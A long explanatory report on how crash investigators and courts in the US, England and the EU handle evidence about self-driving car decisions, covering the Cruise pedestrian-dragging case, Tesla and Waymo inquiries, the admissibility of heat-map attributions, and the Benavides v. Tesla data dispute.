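When the car sensed a collision, its software used the last known positions of nearby objects to determine which side had been hit. Because the tracking data were wrong, it classified the crash as a side impact. It then tried to pull over in the outermost lane, a milder response than the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal collision with a person.

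The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its stored map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop and the car drove off. Exponent calls the misjudged impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. From Exponent's description, correcting either one would have left the car where it was, so the two look equal under the but-for test.

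The wrong position contributed to the car moving off, but Exponent found from the log that the system's failure to keep recognising the pedestrian did not. The collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as if it were a person.

The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault, and not because it had recognised someone underneath. A camera on the left side had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the system detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

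#### What the engineers left open

The public cannot tell why the perception system lost track of the pedestrian or why it failed to recognize the legs, because Cruise redacted much of Exponent's analysis of both. Exponent worked from data supplied by Cruise and could not guarantee that the data were complete.

An attribution for a "person" score at the position of the legs could show how the network interpreted that part of the image. The raw score would be more useful and simpler to record. A score just below the cut-off would suggest that the network had responded to the legs but not strongly enough, while a score near zero would suggest that it had not recognised them at all, leaving little for a heat map to explain.

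Before the Nissan reached the pedestrian, the paths that Cruise's trained network predicted for the two already pointed to a possible collision. The robotaxi's planner checked whether either path would cross its own but did not consider what would happen if they hit each other. Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor, but adds that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision.

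That last remark appears inconsistent with Exponent's own figures. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided touching her if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, so the system had about two seconds to detect this and respond. An automated system that perceived the scene correctly could have braked in time, even if most human drivers could not.

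To answer this question, an analyst could replay the crash with the pedestrian's predicted path moved into the robotaxi's lane just after the Nissan's impact, and see whether the planner brakes in time. An attribution for the prediction network might also show whether the approaching Nissan influenced the path the network predicted for the pedestrian. Neither method is needed to explain the decision to pull over, because engineers had written the rules that produced it and could read them.

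#### What Cruise told its regulators

The robotaxi's full recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but nobody at Cruise received a notification until 6:28. By then, a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, and an engineer had posted a message at 3:45 about the car's second movement. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials that day.

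Cruise's staff planned to play the full video and let officials ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, but took ten days to give one to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended the company's permit on 24 October. Cruise left the dragging out of the written reports it sent NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash, and included it only in the 30-day report.

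The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that employees had meant to mislead them. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors conditionally deferred the charge for three years. A separate NHTSA order required Cruise to pay $1.5 million. Cruise also amended four crash reports to add details of what its driving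 system had done.

The log was good enough to explain the dragging, but regulators depended on the company to tell them what was in it. They would have depended on the company for recorded attributions too, and even an accurate one could have misled them. The system had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute, so a heat map from that period might have highlighted her strongly. On the night of the crash, Cruise's chief executive made a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting her, though the company did not use it.

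The length of a recording matters for the same reason. Cruise's first video from the car ran for 14 seconds and ended before the second movement. If first contact had triggered a recorder built to the 2026 UN rules, its images would have covered the next seven seconds, including most of the dragging but not the final stop.

### Tesla and Waymo

The Uber and Cruise logs contained labels, tracks and predicted paths. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which the company has moved to an end-to-end design, works mainly from cameras. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software breaks traffic laws, covering about 2.9 million cars. The agency had 58 reports, including some about cars that drove through red lights or into the wrong lane. Six of the reports came from Tesla's own crash reports and described cars that entered a junction on red and then collided with another vehicle.

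NHTSA set out to examine whether the software could detect traffic signals, display them correctly to the driver and respond to them. It also wanted to know what warning drivers received and how long they had to react. Some drivers had complained that the screen showed the wrong traffic light colour.

In a modular system, a wrong traffic-light colour on the screen would be a strong clue to the car's decision, because the planner would normally use the same information. But an end-to-end model's planned path may not depend on what the screen shows, so a logged "red" or "green" would not prove what the car had acted on.

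Attributions are more likely to help here than in either of the earlier cases because a traffic light is small, has clear edges and stays in one place. If a car drives through a red light while the signal for the next lane is green, an attribution for the planned speed might highlight the green light. If the investigator then covers that light in the stored images and the model plans to stop, the investigator has found a but-for cause that no object log would have contained.

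Several of the reports to NHTSA concerned the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and the agency noted that Tesla had since taken action there. When a fault recurs at a known place, engineers can test it repeatedly and collect many images of the place, so they depend less on what one car stored.

An earlier NHTSA inquiry, opened in October 2024, covered four crashes of Teslas in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency asked whether the software could detect poor camera visibility and respond properly. Attributions would be harder to use here because heat maps are poor at revealing causes spread over the whole image, as the tests with blurred backgrounds showed. Replaying the images with the glare reduced would be a more direct test.

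NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's robotaxis in October 2025 after video from Atlanta showed one driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo said that the bus had been partly blocking a driveway and that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign from its position. In December 2025 the company recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported a series of similar cases, some after Waymo had updated the software. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

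Video from outside the car could show that a robotaxi had passed a stopped bus, but not why. Images from the robotaxi's own cameras could test Waymo's claim about the view in Atlanta, and an object list might show whether the system had recognised a school bus. If the list contained a bus with its stop arm out and the car still drove past, an analyst would next examine the network that generates the trajectory. They could hide the stop arm and see whether the planned path changed.

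If it did not, the trajectory network had probably given the stop arm no weight. Retraining that network would then be more likely to fix the problem than improving the detector. This distinction matters after a recall, when regulators have to judge whether a company has fixed the cause or only the cases it knew about.

If the car in the Tempe crash had used an end-to-end model, the NTSB could still have had the same sensor data and speeds, and planned paths showing no attempt to avoid the woman until very late. It could not have discovered that each change of label erased her past positions, because the log would have contained neither labels nor positions. Investigators would have had to rerun the exact model on the stored images and find out by experiment whether the plan responded to her at all, and from which moment. Attributions recorded during the drive would have let them check that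 the rerun matched what had happened on the road.

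## How courts and experts would treat an attribution as evidence

Crash investigators can use any record they find helpful, but courts have rules about evidence. If one side in a lawsuit offers an attribution, such as a heat map, the court decides whether it is admissible, meaning whether the judge or jury may consider it. If it is admitted, the judge or jury then decides its weight, which is how far it moves them towards one side's account, and they may give it almost none.

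In an English civil case, a judge usually sits without a jury and relevant evidence is generally admissible, so most of the argument would be about how much weight the attribution deserves. American judges often have to decide what a jury may see, and they screen expert evidence for reliability before admitting it. No court in either country appears to have ruled on an attribution from a car crash.

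### A crash near roadworks

Pattinson and colleagues therefore worked through an invented British case. On a wet, overcast day, a car is driving itself while the person responsible for it, called the user-in-charge in British law, reads a book. The car slows, gives no warning and hits a bollard about 10 metres before roadworks, damaging the car and slightly injuring the user. Signs had announced the roadworks a kilometre earlier, but passing traffic had splashed them with mud. The manufacturer had told users, in the manual and on the car's display, not to use self-driving in roadworks.

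The insurer holds the user 80% responsible for using the system where it was not meant to work. The user replies that the car had not yet reached the roadworks, and sues. Each side then sets out its case in formal statements called pleadings:

- **The user against the manufacturer.** The manufacturer negligently produced a car that failed to recognise the signs, warn the user or avoid the bollard.
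- **The user against the insurer.** The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself.
- **The manufacturer's defence.** The car was not driving itself. If it was, the user had let it drive outside its permitted conditions, and the rain hid the bollard and signs so well that a careful human would have crashed too. Any liability should fall by 80%.
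- **The insurer's defence.** The policy was in force, but the insurer neither admits nor denies that the car was driving itself. It should pay no more than 20%, and if the manufacturer was negligent, the manufacturer should reimburse it in full.

Pattinson and colleagues list nine questions for the court, along with the evidence that might bear on them. They do not match the two item by item, but a plausible match looks like this:

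| Question | Recorder data | Video | Explanation of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the car driving itself? | Yes | No | No |
| Did it warn the user to take over? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a careful driver have seen the bollard? | No | Mostly | No |
| Could a careful driver have avoided it? | Partly, from speed and braking | Mostly | No |
| Did the car recognise the bollard, and what did it decide? | Partly | No | Partly |
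| Did it recognise the signs, and what did it decide? | Partly | No | Partly |
| Was the approach to the roadworks within the permitted conditions? | Partly, from position | Partly | No |
| What legal force did the manufacturer's warning have? | No | No | No |
| Did the car drive as safely as a careful and competent human? | Partly | Partly | Rarely |

An explanation of the model mainly helps answer the two questions about what the car recognised, and the user may win without an answer to either. Pattinson and colleagues assume that the recorder shows the car was driving itself and gave no warning. In that case, the user was entitled to read while the car drove, and Pattinson and colleagues expect that the court will not let the manufacturer rely on the wording of its manual. The insurer should then accept the claim.

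The cause matters more in the second dispute, where the insurer tries to recover its money from the manufacturer. Suppose a heat map for the planned speed leaves the muddy signs dark. This would be some evidence that the car failed to recognise them, though it could also have recognised them and given them no weight. The manufacturer would answer that nobody could have read the signs, and video from other cars would settle that better than any attribution. The legal standard, a careful and competent driver, concerns the car's performance, so a court can often apply it without knowing what happened inside the network.

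### Is an explanation hearsay?

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it states. If a witness repeats a neighbour's claim that the car ran a red light, the other side can't question the neighbour. Pattinson and colleagues argue that explanations of a neural network resemble hearsay. Such an explanation estimates how different factors influenced a decision rather than recording what the model did. It rests on data that may be incomplete, inaccurate or misinterpreted, so they doubt it could prove a fact on its own, even to the civil standard of "more likely than not".

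They use the argument against a British government policy paper, which proposed that self-driving cars need only be about as explainable as human drivers. But drivers' accounts are also partly reconstructions. A driver who testifies "I braked because I saw the child" is giving their best account of a process they can't observe directly. Courts hear this testimony because the other side can question the driver, which isn't possible with a heat map.

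The comparison with hearsay has limited legal force. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, English civil courts can't exclude evidence merely because it is hearsay. A judge deciding how much weight to give hearsay considers such things as whether the statement was made at the time of the event, whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent what happened, and whether the account was edited. These questions are also sensible for a heat map, whether or not it counts as hearsay.

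Whether an attribution counts as hearsay matters more in a criminal trial, where hearsay can be inadmissible. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Guide to the Criminal Procedure Amendment Rules 2025* (2025) quotes the definition of hearsay in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, "a statement not made in oral evidence in the proceedings". Under the Act, only a person can make a statement, so scores calculated by software seem to fall outside the definition. Where the accuracy of a machine's output depends on information from a person, section 129 requires proof that the information was accurate. An analyst chooses the baseline and the output to be explained, but whether these choices count as "information" is an open question.

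American federal law also limits hearsay to statements by people. Becker's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a Florida lawyer's comment on a proposed evidence rule, argues that AI outputs "do not constitute testimony and do not express human opinion." If that is right, the hearsay rule does not exclude an attribution, even an unreliable one.

An attribution more closely resembles expert opinion. An engineer who estimates a car's speed from skid marks did not see the crash, and the estimate depends on assumptions about the tyres and the road. Courts accept such evidence because the engineer can explain the method and another engineer can check it. An analyst can likewise explain how an attribution was computed, and another analyst can check it if the other side has the model and the images.

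Storing the attribution during the drive would only partly answer the objection that it is post-hoc. Pattinson and colleagues call a method "post-hoc" if engineers apply it to an already trained model, so even a heat map computed in the second before a crash is post-hoc. Recording the map at the time makes it a reliable record of a calculation, but experts would still have to infer whether that calculation shows what the network used.

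A replay answers more of the objection if both sides can run it. An opposing expert who suspects that the network reacted to a poster rather than the pedestrian can cover the poster and see whether the network's response changes, which is about as close as anyone can come to cross-examining a neural network. If only the manufacturer can run the replay, the comparison with hearsay becomes much stronger, because the court has to rely on an interested party's account of what the model did and can't check it. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash with its improved software was of this kind.

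### The English presumption about computers

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that section on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law, and the older presumption that "mechanical instruments" work properly took its place.

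The presumption can be rebutted. According to EWI, a British body for expert witnesses, a party who shows that the software may have malfunctioned shifts the burden to whoever relies on the software. However, Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that someone without access to the system is unlikely to have the evidence needed to show this.

The Post Office cases show that courts can convict people on faulty computer evidence. According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, based on figures from the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting software. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

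The presumption's role in this is less clear than campaigners sometimes suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, which is sympathetic to reform, says its author knows of no case involving a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. Courts may have trusted the figures because they came from a computer. If so, repealing the presumption alone would not stop a judge from trusting a heat map for the same reason.

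Strictly applied, the presumption would give an attribution little support. It supports the claim that the computer calculated the scores correctly, but a computer that is working properly can still produce an unfaithful map. The network driving the car that hit the pedestrian may also have been working as its engineers built it. A lawyer who argued that the map must show the cause of the crash because the computer was working would be applying the rule well beyond its purpose.

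Reform has moved slowly. In January 2025, the government asked for views in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). EWI reports that the ministry wanted any change to cover only evidence generated by software, including AI, and to exclude what a device just captures or records. Such a change would cover a crash log's heat maps and reasoning traces but not its camera images. It would also cover a list of detected objects, because a neural network generates the list, even though it looks like a recording.

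Members of the House of Lords tried to amend the Victims and Courts Bill to set admissibility requirements for computer evidence in criminal cases, as JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) describes. In the debate of 10 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a peer complained that the government's preferred change to court procedure rules left the presumption in place, and asked whether civil courts would follow. Baroness Kidron asked how someone could contest a computer's output "without having proper access to the system", a problem that anyone injured by a self-driving car also faces.

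The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that the computer worked. It approved draft rules to make parties comply with existing hearsay law, including section 129, and sent them for consultation with the peers who had spoken. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the committee made on 29 June, did not change the part on hearsay. Even if adopted, the draft rules would not apply to most claims over car crashes, because those are civil.

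### The American test for expert evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering it must show that, more likely than not, it meets four conditions:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
2. The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
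4. The expert has applied them reliably to the case.

For the third condition, judges often use the factors listed in the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. These are whether the method can be tested, whether other researchers have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Many crash suits go to state courts. Most states have a similar test, but courts in some, including New York, ask mainly about general acceptance.

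Suppose the injured pedestrian from the imagined crash sues, and the manufacturer's expert offers a heat map to show that the network had registered the pedestrian. The method does well on testing and peer review, since many experiments on heat maps have been published. It does worst on standards, because none exist for attributions from a crash.

Engineers widely use heat maps to look for faults, but they have not agreed that a map proves why a network made a particular decision. Krishna and colleagues found that data scientists have no principled way to choose between methods that disagree. An expert's testimony that the field accepts Grad-CAM is therefore incomplete unless it says for what purpose the field accepts it.

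An expert also has no general error rate to quote for attributions. The closest figures for a driving model come from PlanT 2.0, where between a quarter and a half of the objects that the attention weights flagged measurably affected the plan. A different method or model could do much better or worse.

A laboratory could measure the error rate for one software version. Suppose it removes pedestrians from several hundred recorded scenes. The heat map marks the pedestrian brightly in 85% of the scenes where the removal changes the planned speed, and in 30% of the scenes where it doesn't. If a juror started out thinking it equally likely that the pedestrian did or did not affect the plan, a bright mark would raise the probability to

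0.85 / (0.85 + 0.30) = 0.74

That would meet the civil standard on this point, but it would not be proof beyond reasonable doubt. Both percentages are invented, and real ones measured on ordinary driving might not hold for crashes. Crashes are unusual almost by definition, so the method may fail more often on them.

Measuring the heat map's error rate also requires the model. A laboratory that has the model can remove the pedestrian from the crash images and report how the planned speed changes, and a judge should find that result easier to admit than the heat map. The map's error rate is therefore most useful if someone measured it before the crash and the model is no longer available.

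The second and fourth conditions concern the particular case. The other side would ask whether the expert had the right images and software version, and whether the expert chose the method before seeing any maps.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by submitting a machine's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four conditions to machine-generated evidence that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

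A heat map needs so much interpretation that a party would nearly always call an expert, and Rule 702 would then apply directly. The new Rule 707 would matter more for text. A sentence in the car's log such as "Brake hard because a pedestrian has suddenly stepped out" seems to need no expert to explain it, so a lawyer might offer it as an ordinary business record. Under the new rule, the manufacturer would have to show that the model produces such sentences by a reliable method. That would be difficult, because the text and the driving were only weakly connected in the models tested so far.

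The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department opposed the new rule because Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and the needs it addressed were speculative. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, but an association of trial lawyers thought it was too broad.

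In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. In June the body above it sent the draft back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer, Williams's law firm. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) says the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect. Until then, a judge offered a bare reasoning trace has to rely on the existing rules.

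### What lawyers have to prove

Even a reliable attribution is useful only if it helps to prove something the law requires. In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger start from what a claimant must show. A claimant suing a producer must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A claimant suing a user must usually show that the user breached a duty and that the breach caused the harm.

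A defect might be a failed sensor, faulty hardware, or a system that its designers hadn't trained for the conditions it was driving in. Buiten and colleagues suggest that a court may also need to know how often the whole fleet fails, and in what situations. An attribution for a single crash can't show this. If a network failed to respond to a pedestrian with a bicycle once in 10,000 encounters, a court might judge the design differently than if it did so once in 20, even though the heat map from the crash could be identical in both cases.

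Courts may also want what Buiten and colleagues call second-order explanations, or accounts of the explanations that users received before and during the drive. In the roadworks case, what the display showed the user about roadworks would matter more than which pixels the network responded to. The quality of the producer's testing, risk assessments and oversight is relevant too, much as Uber's weak supervision was in Tempe.

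Some legal scholars are more optimistic about explainable AI. They argue that a negligence case requires an account of what happened, how and why, and that explanation methods can supply the "why" as part of an ordinary accident analysis. If so, courts could decide many AI cases under existing law. The methods might also show that the producer could have foreseen a failure, for example if attribution maps made during testing had repeatedly shown the network ignoring bicycles.

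Attributions may be more useful for showing that a producer could have foreseen a failure than for explaining the crash itself. Before selling the car, the producer has the model, ample time and thousands of scenes, so it can check a suspicious pattern by experiment. Internal test reports that showed such a pattern could be stronger evidence of negligence than a disputed attribution map from the crash. Using attributions to explain the crash depends on their being faithful to the model's computation, and scholars who hope to use them this way tend to give faithfulness too little attention.

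Buiten and colleagues are cautious about counterfactual explanations because current techniques do not separate causation from correlation well enough. This is a fair objection to techniques that fit a second model to crash data and use it to predict what would have happened. It applies much less to replaying the car's own model with one object removed, because the analyst made the change and can observe its effect on the output.

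They also observe that a court may not always need to know exactly what happened inside the system and can instead ask whether the producer tested the car adequately for the environment and marketed it responsibly. A producer, they argue, should not escape liability by claiming "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know". They suggest that if a more explainable design was feasible and reasonable, choosing an opaque one might count towards a finding of defect. On that view, a company that recorded nothing about its model's decisions could be worse off in court than one that recorded imperfect attributions.

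### How people read heat maps

Pattinson and colleagues warn that an explanation's wording, emphasis and framing can bias how people understand it, and that people's preconceptions also affect how they interpret it. Experiments on image classifiers show roughly how large the problem is.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise the object in a new image, after showing them how it had handled similar ones. Participants who also saw heat maps were right slightly more often, 60.7% of the time compared with 55.1% for those who did not. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

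Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested 320 lay people and 11 experts in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*. Heat maps helped people judge a classifier's answers no more than similar training images did. People working with the classifier and its heat maps were worse at telling dog breeds apart than the classifier alone.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) reports the most worrying result for a courtroom. It tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, on nearly 1,000 people. In one task, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another, they used the explanations to pick the correct prediction out of four and were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

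People in the three experiments were too easily convinced by explanations of wrong decisions, and a jury may be looking at such an explanation after a crash. None of the experiments involved jurors or a driving decision, and a trial also has lawyers who challenge the other side's exhibits. But a bright patch over a pedestrian is easier to remember than a technical objection to the attribution's baseline.

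A judge could reduce the risk by requiring the expert to show more than one image. A map from a second method, or from a copy of the network with randomised weights, would let jurors see how much of the pattern does not depend on what the network learned. Testing the network on altered images may be better still, because it shows directly what changes a decision.

### Who can challenge the manufacturer's expert

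Courts rely on opposing experts to expose weak evidence, but few people can examine a manufacturer's private driving system. Pattinson and colleagues point out that if the system is unique, its manufacturer or developer may be the only party able to give evidence about it. An outside expert needs to know machine learning, statistics, programming, the particular explanation tools and how self-driving cars work. Even then, the expert starts out knowing much less about the system than the engineers who built it.

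In the roadworks case, suppose the manufacturer's expert produces an explanation that the car detected the roadworks too late because of rain. The user would need an expert to find out whether that is true or whether, say, the network's training data included few muddy signs. If the user can't afford one, Pattinson and colleagues think the court is more likely to accept the explanation. The problem is worse when the claim is small, because someone with minor injuries and a damaged car can't sensibly pay for weeks of work on a neural network.

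Even Exponent and the NTSB relied on Cruise and Uber for much of their data. A private claimant, without a federal agency's powers or a company's invitation to investigate, would probably find that data harder to get.

Courts can manage with fewer experts when expertise is scarce. An English civil court can direct both sides to use a single joint expert, and a US federal judge can appoint an expert under Rule 706. This saves money and removes some partisanship, but if there is only one expert, a mistake may go unnoticed. Since thousands of cars run the same network, it might work better for an independent laboratory to test each software version once and make the results available in every case that involves it.

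An expert without access to the model can still ask which output the heat map explains, what baseline was used, who chose the frame, and how many other frames and methods the manufacturer tried. The expert can also ask whether the raw scores add up as the method requires. Finally, the expert can ask whether anyone removed the pedestrian from the frame and reran the model, and if not, why not. If the manufacturer has the model and can't answer that last question, the court has a good reason to put little weight on its heat map.

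## Who must hand over the record and who pays

The company that makes a self-driving car usually holds the sensor data, the model and the software for computing attributions, while the person the car hit may have only medical bills and a police report. Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that this gap in knowledge has long hindered claims over complicated products. The gap can also delay official investigators. Fortune (2018) reported that a Tesla that hit a highway barrier in California that year had stored its data in a format only Tesla could read.

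The law can force the company to hand over its records or let the victim win without them. The more it lets victims win without the records, the less they need an explanation of the model.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

One American lawsuit over Autopilot led to a long dispute over a single file. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver, so the car was not legally self-driving. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts.

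On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limits the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62 mph. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, passed a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

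The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot aborted about 1.65 seconds before the collision, with no cause given. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking.

The victims' lawyers wanted the "snapshot", a package of data that the car compiles after a crash. Tesla can turn it into a video showing what the software detected and planned. According to the same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the lawyers began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward camera and some logs, but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the snapshot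 and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, more than five years earlier.

Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how the file was nearly lost. The car uploaded it within moments of the crash, received confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. Two months later, a police investigator took the computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. In 2024 Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to check what data was on it. The victims' data specialist, known online as greentheonly, objected that starting it could destroy the evidence. He worked from a copy of its contents instead and found the key data within minutes.

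A Tesla engineer's testimony suggested that someone at the company had probably deleted a copy of the data from its central database. But Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld or destroyed anything on purpose, and called its failure negligent. The victims had asked her to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proven. She refused both requests, partly because the victims had the data three months before the trial, but ordered Tesla to pay what the recovery and testing had cost them.

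A different Florida court was harsher in another case against Tesla. In an October 2025 order quoted by CleanTechnica (2025), the court found that Tesla had shown "deliberate disregard" for two 2023 disclosure orders. Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of testing documents, photos and videos four days before the hearing.

In the Benavides trial, both sides relied on the recovered snapshot. The video showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the parked Tahoe. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The victims' lawyer pointed out that the car had never warned McGee that the road was ending.

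Some arithmetic supports each of them. At 62 mph, the car covered the last 170 feet in 1.9 seconds. If it had started braking there at 7 m/s², it would have hit the Tahoe at about 15 mph. At Autopilot's limit of 45 mph, it could have started braking as late as 116 feet away and still stopped in time. These figures assume the brakes act at once, but they suggest both McGee's speed and the lack of braking mattered.

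A heat map would have added little, because the snapshot already showed that the car had detected the people and the Tahoe. To find out why the car did not brake, an engineer would have had to check the rules for emergency braking and rerun the software with the accelerator released.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Electrek puts the compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. According to Fortune (2025), the victims had been willing to settle for $60 million, but Tesla refused.

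*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists the three alleged design defects: the car did not block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, did not use a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and did not brake for hazards outside its lane. Arguing the first two did not require looking inside a neural network. Tesla's own manual described Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, as intended only for highways and limited-access roads. Tesla's records showed that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, and had often carried on by parking briefly and re-engaging Autopilot.

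It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the jury. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions, when discussing the punitive damages, suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data. Two experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) pointed instead to the lack of road restrictions, weak monitoring of drivers and Tesla's marketing. But someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant impact, and Tesla (2025) cited the data evidence as one reason for a new trial.

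Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. Business groups and several states have backed the company. The Chamber argues in its brief that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that such verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety features.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Tesla argues that Florida law bars them in this case, or at least caps them at three times its share of the compensation, about $127 million. It relies on a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages over similar complaints about Autopilot. Judge Bloom had found that case different because its record appeared to lack evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce case page (2026) still listed Tesla's appeal as pending.

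### What American law asks for

State law governs most American claims over a crash. A claimant can argue that the car was defective, or that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

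A replay can help with the second test. Suppose an analyst lowers the model's threshold for braking, and the car in the imagined crash then plans to stop in time. If the changed model also completes hundreds of ordinary drives without braking needlessly, the claimant has evidence of a better design. An attribution might help the analyst choose which change to try, but it can't show that the change would make the car safer.

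Before a trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve the data it has, but it has no general duty to create an attribution. If electronic data is lost, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume the data was unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. A company that routinely erases its logs after 30 days, before anyone has complained, may therefore face no penalty.

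Under a 2015 federal law, the data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee. This helps private owners, but not a pedestrian who was hit by a robotaxi and wants to sue the company that owns it. The law also doesn't cover the much larger logs on company servers.

Regulators have stronger powers. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and a June 2025 amendment gave them five days to report the most serious ones. The reports include a short narrative and facts such as the car's speed and what it hit, but not what led the model to act as it did. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative and the software version confidential. The NTSB can subpoena records, but courts cannot admit its conclusions about the cause in a suit for damages. They can admit its investigators' factual reports, so a timeline like the one from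 the Tempe crash could help a victim in court.

### The European Union: disclose or face a presumption

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which each member state must write into national law, changes the legal position of someone with no access to the model. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Cars placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, so two robotaxis on the same street may fall under different rules.

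The new directive treats software as a product. A firm that supplies a defective driving network can be liable alongside the carmaker, and a company that builds robotaxis only for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a later software update introduced the defect, if the update was within its control.

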